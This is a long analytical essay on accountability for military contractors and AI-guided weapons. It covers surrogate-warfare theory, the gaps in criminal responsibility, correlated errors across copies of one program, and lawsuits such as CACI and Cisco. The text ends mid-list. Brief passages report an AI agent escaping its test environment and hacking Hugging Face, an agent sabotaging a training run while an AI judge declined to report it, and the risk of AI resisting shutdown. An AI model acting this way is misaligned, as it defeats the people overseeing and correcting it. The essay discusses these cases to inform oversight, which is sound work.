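Krieg and Rickli's theory of surrogate warfare puts contractors and machines in a single category. Their book *Surrogate warfare* (2019) describes a patron, which can be a state or an armed group, that hands the burdens of fighting to "human and/or technological substitutes in order to minimize the costs of war". Rickli's article for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *Surrogate warfare and the transformation of war in the 2020s* (2021), lists commercial military companies, mercenaries, insurgents, online bots, drones and robots among the surrogates. Rickli distinguishes surrogate warfare from the older idea of proxy warfare, in which one party fights through another, because technology has now become a surrogate "in its own right".

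Using contractors or drones can reduce the political risk of force as well as the expense. According to E-International Relations' *Remote Warfare and the Utility of Military and Security Contractors*, dead contractors rarely make the news, and society does not honour them as it does soldiers. A destroyed drone attracts even less attention. Dickinson argues that contractors and autonomous weapons have together made it easier for American presidents to use force without Congress. When military casualties are few, government lawyers can argue that an operation is too small to count as a war under the Constitution or as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval.

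A patron that uses a surrogate to shed risk also gives up some control. Williams (2020), reviewing *Surrogate Warfare*, explains that human surrogates pursue their own priorities to some degree, and that technological ones may come to act too fast for meaningful human control. Krieg, who helped develop the theory, went further in the interview *Surrogate warfare* (Robert, 2021). He said that a patron always keeps a degree of control over a surrogate, but that people can no longer control AI, which changes "all the parameters" of the relationship. He therefore thinks that AI does not fit easily into the category of surrogate.

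Krieg's claim about control is too sweeping. A commander can confine a drone to one valley for twenty minutes, and most patrons cannot restrict a militia that tightly. Contractors can also walk away, and a government cannot order them to stay and fight, according to E-International Relations. A commander has unusually tight control over a machine before launch but may have very little afterwards.

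For accountability, the idea's larger weakness is its breadth. It groups rebels, internet trolls and drones together because states use them all from the same motive. That motive explains well why states delegate, but a court cannot use it to decide whom to hold responsible. Williams also criticises Krieg and Rickli for not considering whether the law of armed conflict could apply to software engineers, a question that arises for machines but not for militias.

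### Why no existing analogy fits

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, Crootof (2018) argues against borrowing law from one kind of fighter for another. Crootof begins with the two usual comparisons, which treat an autonomous weapon as a weapon or as a soldier and lead to different bodies of law. The law of weapons deals with design, so a state reviews a new weapon before it enters service. The law of combatants deals with behaviour and relies on training and the threat of punishment.

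The choice of analogy, weapon or soldier, can settle a legal question before anyone has examined it. Crootof's example is the rule of distinction. Under that rule, a weapon is lawful if soldiers can aim it at military targets only, and many autonomous weapons pass that test. A soldier has to tell civilians from fighters unaided, which Crootof judged beyond the machines of 2018. Campaigners for a ban and their opponents both switch between the analogies as it suits them. The campaigners describe killer robots that cannot show mercy, then cite earlier bans on weapons as precedent. Their opponents say an autonomous weapon is only another weapon, but praise it for never getting tired or angry.

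Treating an AI system as a weapon understates its capacity for independent action, while treating it as a soldier overstates it. Reviewers have no settled method for assessing a weapon that keeps learning after its approval, since the system in the field may eventually differ from the one that passed. Military training assumes that recruits already have common sense and some basic morality, which software may lack.

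Crootof then considers two less common comparisons, child soldiers and animals. Child soldiers also act independently and may lack the guilty mind that a war crime requires. But states banned their use mainly to protect the children, a reason that doesn't apply to weapons. Animals are the closest match, because they are unpredictable, trainable and incapable of crime. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but it used its own diesel tanks for the training. German tanks ran on petrol, so on the battlefield the dogs looked for the familiar diesel smell of Soviet tanks. Machine-learning systems can fail in the same way when their training data differ from the conditions they meet. The laws of war barely cover animals, however, and Crootof concludes that states need new rules to supplement the old ones.

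Contractors are not on Crootof's list, but the objection applies to them too. Calling an AI system a contractor implies that it can make promises, own property and fear prison. Crootof accepts that an analogy can be right for one question and wrong for another. A self-driving lorry is a vehicle for the purpose of speed limits, but it may be more like a driver when deciding who pays for a crash. Baker uses comparison in this more limited way in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, drawing on mercenaries and military animals to think through trust, control, accountability and motivation. Baker concludes that the problems are serious but do not justify a ban. This ethical argument does not depend on applying the law of mercenaries to machines, so Crootof's objection barely weakens it.

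### Nothing to lose

An AI system differs from a contractor most plainly in having no wage, career or liberty to lose. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that institutions trust human operators partly because the operators know, when they act, that misusing their authority can damage their future. The paper is about software that runs scientific computers, but the reasoning also applies to weapons. Engineers can retrain a model or switch it off after a failure. This may prevent a repetition, but the prospect of it did not restrain the model when it acted.

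A system might predict that its action will lead to its own shutdown, but this will deter it only if it has a stake in the outcome. DeBardeleben thinks engineers could in principle give it one, but that doing so would probably be unwise, because a system that wanted to keep running might resist shutdown or hide its defects. The record of contractors offers some support for this worry, since the threat of punishment gave them a reason to lie about what had happened as well as a reason to behave well.

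Unlike an AI system, a contractor can be prosecuted, but this difference is smaller in practice than in theory. Prosecutions were so rare that a guard in Baghdad had limited reason to fear prison. He did have reason to fear dismissal, which his company could threaten every day without going to court. Neither threat can deter an AI system.

### Testing, repair and speed

AI systems have some advantages over contractors. Engineers can put software through 10,000 realistic checkpoints before it is used, which nobody can do with a guard before hiring him. Crootof cites a 2016 recommendation by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, to run thousands of simulated cases and then check in the real world that the system behaves as the simulation predicted. The results hold only for conditions like those in the test. This limit is manageable for a weapon in outer space, where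 conditions vary little, but much harder to deal with for a vehicle that might fight in a city one month and a forest the next.

After a mistake, engineers can also correct every copy of a program with one update, whereas retraining every guard in a company takes months and may not work. But an update can introduce a fault, and an enemy who breaks into the system can rewrite it. Crootof adds that states have sometimes avoided a legal review by presenting a new weapon as a minor change to an approved one. Frequent software updates would give them many more opportunities to do so.

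An AI system's speed can make it harder to interrupt than a contractor. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot interrupt a machine because it acts too fast, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Guards can also act within seconds, but they rarely do so hundreds of times a day. On the first day of the war with Iran, strikes averaged at least one every 86 seconds, although many crews were working at once.

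An accident outside the military shows how far an AI system can get before anyone stops it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben reports that the agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each step. The agent was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set. OpenAI had also made it less likely to refuse hacking tasks and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore objects to calling the agent "rogue", because the word draws attention away from the people who made those choices.

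### A thousand guards and a thousand copies

Copies of one program also share its faults. Suppose 1,000 guards at separate checkpoints each have to judge one ambiguous car, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly opening fire. If their mistakes are independent, the expected number of wrongful shootings is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so the total will almost always fall between 3 and 20. The chance that all 1,000 make the mistake is effectively zero.

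If 1,000 copies of one program replace the guards, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that the conditions, perhaps an unusual kind of dust, will trigger a fault they all share, then all 1,000 will wrongly shoot someone on an average of one day in 100. On the other days none will. The expected number of wrongful shootings per day is still 10, but the standard deviation is now about 99 and the worst case is 1,000.

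A regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference between the guards and the copies. Short trials could also mislead. The first day would almost certainly reveal some errors by the guards, but 50 days of trials would have a 60 per cent chance of revealing none by the copies. Simulating 500 days would cut the chance of missing the fault to less than 1 per cent, provided that the simulation includes the dust.

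Both cases are extremes. Real copies see different cars from different angles, so they will not all fail together. But even a weak correlation between errors can matter. For n decisions with error rate p and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the variance of the number of errors is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. In this example, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32.

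Guards are not fully independent of one another either. They share training and rumours, such as the radio report of incoming fire at Nisour Square. Yet most of that team did not shoot, whereas identical AI systems in the same convoy might all have acted the same way.

A second AI system is a weaker check on the first if both come from similar models. DeBardeleben describes simulations by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report the sabotage. DeBardeleben recommends reviewers with different information, different goals and, where possible, different software. Even these reviewers may share blind spots, because developers train many models on similar data.

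### The system and its supplier

Discussions of AI and contractors often mix up two comparisons. They may compare the contractor to the AI system, because it carries out the task, or to the company that supplies the system, because it signs the contract and gets paid. The six routes to accountability work very differently in the two cases.

| Route | If the AI system is the contractor | If the supplier is the contractor |
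|---|---|---|
| Criminal trials | There is no defendant to punish | Prosecutors may be able to charge staff or, in some countries, the company |
| Civil suits | It has no money and no legal standing | Victims can try to sue, subject to the company's defences |
| State responsibility | It resembles any other equipment that a state's forces use | The answer depends on whether the law attributes the company's conduct to the state |
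| Contract terms | Engineers can build limits on place, time and target into the software | The government can inspect, withhold payment or end the deal |
| Codes and certification | Assessors can test the product | Assessors can examine the company's conduct |
| Administrative and legislative oversight | Investigators can study logs | Investigators can question managers and engineers |

The first comparison is useful mainly for prevention, because it draws attention to testing, built-in limits and monitoring, the parts of the principal's job that a machine sometimes makes easier. It is a poor guide to what should happen after an unlawful attack, and it can give the supplier an excuse to blame the software. DeBardeleben's rule for inquiries is that the organisation using the system is responsible for the deployment and the model is only a component.

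For punishment and compensation, the contractor should be compared with the company behind the AI system, because a company has revenue, a reputation and employees who can go to prison. A company can also refuse work, as a human contractor can. Google withdrew from Project Maven largely because its staff objected, Williams notes, while the software it had been developing had no way to refuse.

The supplier of an AI system is still an imperfect match for Blackwater, whose own employees fired the shots. A company that sells a finished program and leaves is closer to an arms manufacturer. A company whose engineers update the program during a war, adjust its settings and help soldiers interpret its output is much closer to a private military company. The same company may do both.

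The supplier also influences what the system does even when its engineers are absent. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call developers and platform providers "shadow principals" because an AI agent may reflect their goals as well as its user's. Their subject is digital markets, but an army that buys a targeting system also acquires the supplier's decisions about what the software ranks highly and what it refuses to do. Some of those decisions may make an attack less likely, as with Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons, while others may simply benefit the company. The officer who approves a target may not know that the supplier made these decisions.

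## Can criminal law reach an unlawful killing by an AI-guided weapon?

In most of the contractor cases, someone had made a plainly criminal choice, and the difficulty was finding a court with jurisdiction over that person and a government willing to prosecute. Military AI tends to make jurisdiction easier to establish but a crime harder to prove. The person who launches an autonomous weapon is usually a soldier, and an army can court-martial its own soldiers wherever they serve. But if the weapon kills people nobody meant to kill, the court may find that no one involved had a guilty mind.

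### What a prosecutor has to prove

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall, 2019) explains the statute's demanding mental requirement, which for most crimes is both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the judges interpreted the second option as requiring virtual certainty. An officer who thinks an attack has a one in three chance of killing only civilians falls far short of that standard.

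Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Neither is enough for most war crimes under the Rome Statute, but the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for some. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, covers attacks on civilians made "wilfully", which the ICRC interprets in its commentary as including recklessness. An officer's guilt could therefore depend on which body of law applies.

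National prosecutors can also charge ordinary crimes. American military law punishes involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence, and a civilian jury convicted the two Blackwater trainers in Kabul of involuntary manslaughter without having to decide whether they had committed a war crime. Scholars who write only about war crimes therefore make the gap look somewhat wider than it is. But McDougall doubts that even the lower standard of recklessness would cover an operator who used a well-tested weapon as its makers intended, because a reasonable person might have done the same.

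### A bus mistaken for a tank

Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines an autonomous weapon that is supposed to attack military targets, such as a tank, but attacks a bus full of civilians. The case is easy if somebody meant it to hit the bus, but harder if nobody did.

The operator who launched the weapon expected it to hit a tank and so did not intend to attack civilians. A prosecutor might argue that the operator should have stopped the weapon. Bo points out that the main war-crimes provisions describe actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack, rather than failures to act. Most national legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm, and the 1977 protocol requires states to punish serious failures of this kind. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a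 provision on omissions, and scholars still disagree about the effect of the deletion.

The duty to call off an unlawful attack is fairly well established, but the operator must also have been able to call it off. An operator with four seconds to decide, and no information except the weapon's label of "tank", has neither the time nor a reason to intervene. If the operator knew that civilian vehicles were among the military ones and let the attack continue anyway, that looks like recklessness, and the outcome depends on the court.

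Neither treaty contains a separate war crime of attacking without distinguishing between soldiers and civilians. International judges have treated such attacks as attacks on civilians, but failing to aim properly is not the same as aiming at civilians. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of an earlier article by Bo, even a lower standard of guilt based on risk-taking would fail in most cases where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes what the people can perceive and understand.

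McDougall thinks a court could probably convict the operator's commander directly for sending a weapon into a crowded area knowing that it could not reliably tell fighters from civilians, or for continuing to use it after a fault had become obvious. If the commander merely should have known, the prosecutor has to rely on command responsibility. In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. The doctrine is attractive to prosecutors in these cases because the Rome Statute requires only that a military commander "should have known" of the crimes, which amounts to negligence.

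Command responsibility depends on a subordinate who committed a crime. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that this rules out treating a weapon as the subordinate. A commander controls soldiers through orders, training, promotion and discipline, but controls a weapon as a tool. The doctrine also requires commanders to punish offenders or report them to the authorities, and nobody can do either to a machine. The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias take the minority view that a weapon can be a subordinate. They argue that a commander can be responsible for a soldier who has an excuse, such as mental incapacity, so a harmful act should be enough even without a guilty mind. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional among soldiers, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind.

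That leaves the human operator as the only possible subordinate. If the operator honestly believed the bus was a tank, there was no crime for which the commander could be responsible, even if the commander was careless. A prosecutor can therefore use the easier standard for commanders only after meeting the harder one for the operator. Spadaro argues that after the first such mistake both of them are on notice, and a commander who wants to avoid responsibility for a second may have to withdraw the weapon until engineers have fixed it.

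The programmer is usually further from the attack. A programmer who deliberately wrote the software to attack buses could be guilty of committing the crime through an innocent operator. A programmer who merely knew of a weakness is a harder case. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, gives the example of a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting if the programmer knew of this flaw and the officer who used the weapon did not.

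That seems doubtful because, as McDougall notes, an accessory has to assist somebody who commits a crime, and in this example the officer is innocent. McDougall also cites Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who found two more obstacles. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, but programmers usually finish their work before the war begins. An accessory must also act for the purpose of helping the crime, which is different from knowing about a defect.

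An executive at the supplier could in theory be held responsible for the programmers' crimes, because the Rome Statute extends superior responsibility to civilians. The test is stricter than for military officers, since the executive must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Heller points out that the prosecutor would not have to identify the guilty programmer. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the superior's control.

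Heller concludes that AI creates only one new, very narrow gap in command responsibility. It arises when somebody has committed a crime, nobody can identify that person, and the group they belong to is outside any chain of command. But Heller assumes that somebody committed a crime. If nobody did, an executive who cut testing short to win a contract is as safe from a war-crimes charge as a careless commander.

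### How contractors and autonomy divide a decision

Dickinson argues that these failures all arise because autonomy spreads the decision to attack among many people and contracting moves some of them outside the government. Dickinson's example is the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that finds an enemy radar and dives into it. If a Harpy killed civilians out of proportion to the military gain, those who might be responsible would include the operator who could have overridden it, the local commander, the officials who set the policy, whoever wrote the targeting criteria, the engineers, and anyone who supplied the intelligence. The American and British governments have said that the last human to make a decision about the weapon's operation should be responsible. Dickinson objects that no single person really makes that decision.

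Criminal courts have struggled with large organisations before. At Nuremberg, prosecutors asked the tribunal to declare six Nazi organisations criminal, so that later courts could convict people for membership alone. The judges accepted only three and still required proof of what each member knew. Dickinson notes that the legal philosopher David Luban considers the Nazi bureaucracy an easier case than it looks, because officials who claimed ignorance had usually chosen not to find out. A contractor who repairs a drone, by contrast, may genuinely not know what its operators will use it for.

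Dickinson thinks, with good reason, that the two trends together are probably worse than the sum of their effects. When a contractor shoots somebody with a rifle, the officials who hired him may escape liability because he was outside their chain of command, but a court can still try him, as one tried the Nisour Square guards. When a soldier launches an autonomous weapon, the soldier may be innocent, but a commander still has authority over the whole unit and a duty to act on warnings. When a contractor operates the autonomous weapon or feeds it data, the prosecutor may have neither a guilty shooter nor a responsible commander.

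Dickinson's 2018 claim that no fully autonomous weapons were in operation, and that they might still be decades away, is out of date. In 2023, Heller listed offensive uses of weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Russia and Ukraine were also using such weapons against each other, but people normally supervised them, so it was unclear whether any had attacked entirely on their own. The argument about divided decisions is largely unaffected, because Dickinson based it on partly autonomous weapons like the Harpy.

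A more serious objection, from Heller, is that a long list of participants can make a conviction easier, because a prosecutor needs only one person who knew enough, and the system will probably contain a trace of any criminal order or programming. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) likewise argues that an audit trail can make a commander more accountable.

Both are right about cases in which one person knew enough. But suppose an engineer knows that the software mistakes long vehicles for tank transporters at dusk, and an officer knows that buses use a certain road at dusk. Neither knows enough alone to see that the weapon is likely to hit a bus. A court cannot convict either of them by combining what they knew, however good the records are.

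Jens Ohlin, an American law professor, would base a commander's guilt on control. As Dickinson summarises it, the Nuremberg-era doctrines dealt with leaders who used a bureaucracy as their instrument, so what matters is whether the commander controlled the instrument, and the operator need not have a guilty mind. Dickinson answers that people cannot always keep meaningful control over a complex system. Ohlin also accepts that the commander must at least have been reckless, and sometimes nobody was. His approach would therefore cover a commander who knowingly took the risk of using an unreliable weapon, but not one who reasonably trusted it.

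### Do human mistakes go unpunished too?

Some lawyers deny that there is a gap. Charles Dunlap, a former US Air Force lawyer, argues that deploying a weapon one expects to behave unforeseeably is itself a punishable breach. Filler similarly holds that nobody can lawfully use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they plan to use it. McDougall answers that a weapon could pass its legal review and extensive tests and still do something nobody predicted, since no software test covers everything. Conduct can also be unlawful without being criminal. Bo points out that failing to take precautions violates IHL, but neither the Rome Statute nor the 1977 protocol makes it a war crime in itself.

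McDougall accepts that the gap can exist but doubts that it should decide whether states ban or restrict autonomous weapons. Human soldiers also kill civilians without committing a crime, so the same reasoning would require a ban on soldiers. States could also change the criminal law. Geoffrey Corn has proposed punishing officials who buy and field a weapon despite foreseeable failures, and Neha Jain would punish commanders who authorise its use when they should have noticed a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

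McDougall thinks these proposals might encourage more care but would not cover a case in which everybody had been careful. To convict anyone in such a case, states would have to punish someone who had done nothing wrong. In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof proposes relying on civil liability instead.

Heller gives the most detailed comparison with soldiers. A soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. The same is true of a drone operator who attacks funeral mourners in the honest belief that they are Taliban fighters. Heller argues that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists. That depends on whether these weapons will make unpunishable mistakes more often than people do, and Heller expects that they will eventually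 make fewer.

In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons, because in practice people and machines make targeting mistakes together. Programmers choose the training data and decide which patterns of behaviour look suspicious, and the software then shapes what the officer sees. Bo cites a report by the Israeli magazine *+972* on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as targets. A source told the magazine that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If the strike kills the wrong person, it makes little sense to ask whether the officer or the software was at fault. There are also no good statistics on how often soldiers make mistakes without such software, so nobody can show that the machines do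 better.

Bo also rejects the idea that mistakes in war must go unpunished. A so-called mistake can be a series of avoidable failures that the people involved blame on one another. Bo expects prosecutors to focus more on failures to supervise and on foreseeable risks. But this focus could make a scapegoat of an operator who has 20 seconds per target. After accidents involving highly automated aircraft, investigators and the public often blamed the pilot, who was the nearest human but no longer had full control. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anybody for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so nobody knew how judges would rule.

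Heller has the stronger argument about current law. An honest mistake is a defence to most war crimes, whether or not a computer contributed to it. But his comparison considers individual cases, and copies of one program can repeat a mistake many times before the first report reaches headquarters. Under the existing rules, each of those attacks could count as an honest mistake. Bo is therefore right that the law needs to take into account what people did earlier, when they tested the weapon, chose its settings and decided how closely to watch it.

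### The company technician

Civilians make some of those earlier choices. Suppose an autonomous weapon keeps failing to attack real tanks, so a company technician at a forward base lowers its confidence threshold for attacking from 90 to 60 per cent. The technician knows from the test results that the weapon will now mistake more buses for tanks but warns nobody, and a week later it destroys a bus.

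This technician may be the only person involved who was reckless, and the usual excuse for programmers, that they finished work before the war started, does not apply. But the technician is a contractor, not a soldier, so prosecutors would again have to determine which court has jurisdiction. If the technician is an American working abroad under a Pentagon contract, the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act clearly applies, and prosecutors could consider a charge of involuntary manslaughter. If another agency holds the contract, they would face the same dispute as in the Blackwater case over whether the work supported the Pentagon's mission. The Act would not cover a citizen of the host country, and a court-martial of an American technician would raise the question that the Ali case left open.

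An engineer can change the same setting from an office in Virginia instead of at the base, but the Act covers only conduct outside the United States. The federal war-crimes statute applies to Americans wherever they act, but prosecutors would again face the problem of proving a guilty mind. If the engineer is a foreigner working from a third country, an American court may have no jurisdiction. The officer in charge of the weapon may not be responsible either, because the engineer was never under military command.

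## Can victims sue the companies?

A civil suit avoids some of the problems that defeat prosecutors. Victims can sue the company instead of searching for a guilty individual. They usually have to show only that the company was careless, and the jury only has to find their account more likely true than not. Since the US government is immune from damages claims over combat, a company may be the only defendant they can bring to court. But only one lawsuit over the torture at Abu Ghraib reached trial. The former prisoners waited 16 years for a verdict, and an appeals court threw it out less than two years later.

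### The case against CACI

School principal Suhail Al Shimari, fruit seller Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e and journalist Salah Al-Ejaili sued CACI in Virginia in 2008, along with a fourth man whom the judge later dismissed from the case. When the case reached a jury, they argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with the military police who abused them, not that the interrogators had hurt them directly. Each member of a conspiracy is responsible for what the others do, so the plaintiffs did not have to show which interrogator had dealt with which prisoner.

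Judge Henry Floyd (2026) described the evidence against the company in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*. CACI's messages showed that it doubted whether many of the people it was sending to Iraq were qualified to interrogate anyone. The company received reports of abuse at its Virginia headquarters in October 2003 and did nothing to prevent more. Its interrogators officially took orders from Army officers, but the Army supervised them so little that the interrogators were directing the military police.

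The plaintiffs had to overcome more than twenty motions to dismiss, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement by their lawyers. The case also went to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, five times before the appeal against the verdict. It was delayed partly because the Supreme Court kept narrowing the Alien Tort Statute, the law behind the plaintiffs' main claims, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026). After one such ruling in 2013, the trial judge dismissed the claims because the abuse had happened abroad, but the Fourth Circuit revived them in 2014.

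The original complaint also included state-law claims, such as assault and battery. In 2016 the Fourth Circuit warned that some rough treatment might be battery but still a tactic the military could lawfully approve, in which case judges could not review it. The plaintiffs later dropped their state-law claims. Torture is never lawful, so their remaining claims avoided this problem, but all of them now depended on the Alien Tort Statute.

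The first trial, in April 2024, ended with a hung jury. In November a second jury found that CACI had conspired both to torture prisoners and to treat them in a cruel, inhuman and degrading way. It awarded each of the three plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict two to one on 12 March 2026. CACI claimed a share of the government's immunity, but Judge Floyd held that a contractor must first show that the government authorised the specific acts, and CACI had not argued that it did. The company also objected that courts may not review military decisions. Floyd agreed that they cannot review whether such a decision was reasonable, but held that they can decide whether it was lawful.

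### What the Supreme Court closed in Cisco

Congress passed the Alien Tort Statute in 1789, after an assault on a French diplomat in Philadelphia showed that no federal court could deal with such cases. The statute lets federal courts hear a foreigner's suit over a tort (a civil wrong such as assault) "committed in violation of the law of nations". Lawyers hardly used it until 1980, when an appeals court let the family of a Paraguayan teenager sue over his death by torture.

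The statute lets courts hear a case but does not itself give anyone a right to sue. In 2004 the Supreme Court said that judges could, with great caution, create such a right for violations of an international rule. The rule had to be as clear and as widely accepted as the three that English law recognised in the eighteenth century, which prohibited piracy, violations of safe conduct and offences against ambassadors. Several lower courts decided that the ban on torture met this standard.

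On 23 June 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for them that courts may not create any new right to sue over breaches of international law. She reasoned that such suits always affect foreign policy and that only Congress should create rights to sue. Her opinion left only the three historic wrongs as grounds for such suits. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent said the majority had overruled the 2004 decision without admitting it.

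The facts alleged in *Cisco* resemble the supply of a targeting system more closely than the abuses at Abu Ghraib do. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China persecutes, said that the American technology company Cisco had custom-built a surveillance system to help the Chinese authorities find them. They alleged that engineers in California kept upgrading the system, that Cisco later added video surveillance that worked with facial recognition, and that officials used the system to identify people whom they then arrested and tortured. No jury has heard the evidence. After this decision, a supplier that knowingly tailored an AI system to help a government torture people would not be liable under the Alien Tort Statute.

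The justices also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not cover aiding and abetting torture. That Act could not have replaced the prisoners' claims anyway. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) explains that the Act applies to individuals who act under the authority of a foreign nation, and CACI was working for the United States.

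CACI had already asked the Fourth Circuit to reconsider. The plaintiffs argued that their claims survived because they corresponded to piracy, since CACI, like pirates, had committed cruel acts for profit, without any state's authorisation and beyond the reach of any foreign government. The argument had some basis in the court's own words. The court had called the company's people "modern-day pirates" in March, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) points out. The same three judges reversed the verdict on 28 August in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the Fourth Circuit's second decision of the year, and Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, added that piracy means robbery at sea.

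In reversing, the judges did not question the jury's findings about CACI. They ordered the case dismissed "without prejudice", which in principle leaves the men free to sue again. But the men would need another legal basis, and a court might well decide that a new claim over events in 2003 came too late.

Other victims still have some options. EarthRights, a group that brings human rights cases, lists claims under foreign law, state law and other federal statutes, and points to recent verdicts against the banana company Chiquita and the bank BNP Paribas. The Falun Gong plaintiffs are trying to keep their state-law claims in federal court. They argue that the Alien Tort Statute still allows federal courts to hear an ordinary battery claim if the battery also broke international law. Cisco answers that the Constitution does not permit this. Both sides filed briefs in September 2026, according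 to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author has joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. If Cisco wins, the plaintiffs would have to start again in state court.

### The battlefield shield

Claims under state law face a different obstacle. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for some wrongs by its employees, but excludes claims that arise from "the combatant activities" of the armed forces in wartime. The Act does not extend this protection to contractors, but some courts did, through a doctrine called battlefield preemption, under which federal law displaces state law.

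The leading case was *Saleh v. Titan Corp.*, in which other former Abu Ghraib prisoners sued CACI and Titan. Judge Laurence Silberman (2009), writing for a two-judge majority on the D.C. Circuit, held that nobody could bring a tort claim over a contractor's part in combat activities if the military had kept command authority over them. Judge Merrick Garland (2009) dissented, pointing out that the prisoners did not claim the military had authorised the beatings and rapes they described, and that no official had defended such acts. The majority was therefore protecting military decisions that the military had not made. The Fourth Circuit nevertheless adopted the rule and later applied it even to a contractor accused of disobeying the Army.

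That contractor was Fluor, which ran logistics at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army required companies there to hire as many Afghans as possible, to support the local economy. A Fluor subcontractor hired an Afghan named Ahmad Nayeb to work in a vehicle yard. The Army had cleared him although it knew of his past with the Taliban. Base rules required Fluor to escort him whenever he left his work site and to keep him in constant view.

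The Army's investigators found that Fluor did neither properly. Its supervisors were unsure who was responsible for Nayeb, and he checked out tools he didn't need for his job and used them to build a bomb. After his shift on Veterans Day in 2016, he walked around the base unnoticed for nearly an hour, heading towards a five-kilometre race. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, stopped and questioned him, Nayeb detonated the bomb, killing five people and wounding 17. Hencely probably prevented a much worse attack, but he suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. He sued Fluor for negligence in South Carolina, where two of its subsidiaries are based.

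On 22 April 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* that Hencely's claims could go ahead. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law does not displace state law when the government "neither ordered nor authorized" the conduct. A contractor is protected if it is sued for doing what the government told it to do. Fluor could have followed both the Army's instructions and South Carolina negligence law, so the two did not conflict. Hencely still had to prove that Fluor was liable.

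Thomas relied repeatedly on Garland's 2009 dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had joined Silberman's opinion as an appeals judge, was in the minority this time. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that *Hencely* also overturns the tests that the D.C. Circuit and another appeals court had used.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote the dissent, which Kavanaugh and Chief Justice John Roberts joined. He argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, so no state may regulate security on a base in a war zone. He thought a court could not judge Fluor without also judging the Army, which had weighed the danger of admitting a former Taliban member against the benefits of hiring Afghans. Thomas replied that American courts have heard damages claims over wartime conduct since 1804,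 and that Congress can protect contractors by statute.

In 2026, the *Hencely* decision weakened contractors' protection against state-law claims, but the three Iraqis had dropped theirs years before. Nine weeks later, *Cisco* eliminated the only claims they had left.

### A helicopter hatch and a targeting model

The suppliers of equipment have a defence of their own. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the case that created it, a Marine helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the manufacturer should have designed the escape hatch to open inwards, although the government's contract required it to open outwards. The justices worried that such suits would let juries overrule the government's own design decisions. They created the government contractor defence, which a supplier can use if it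 meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
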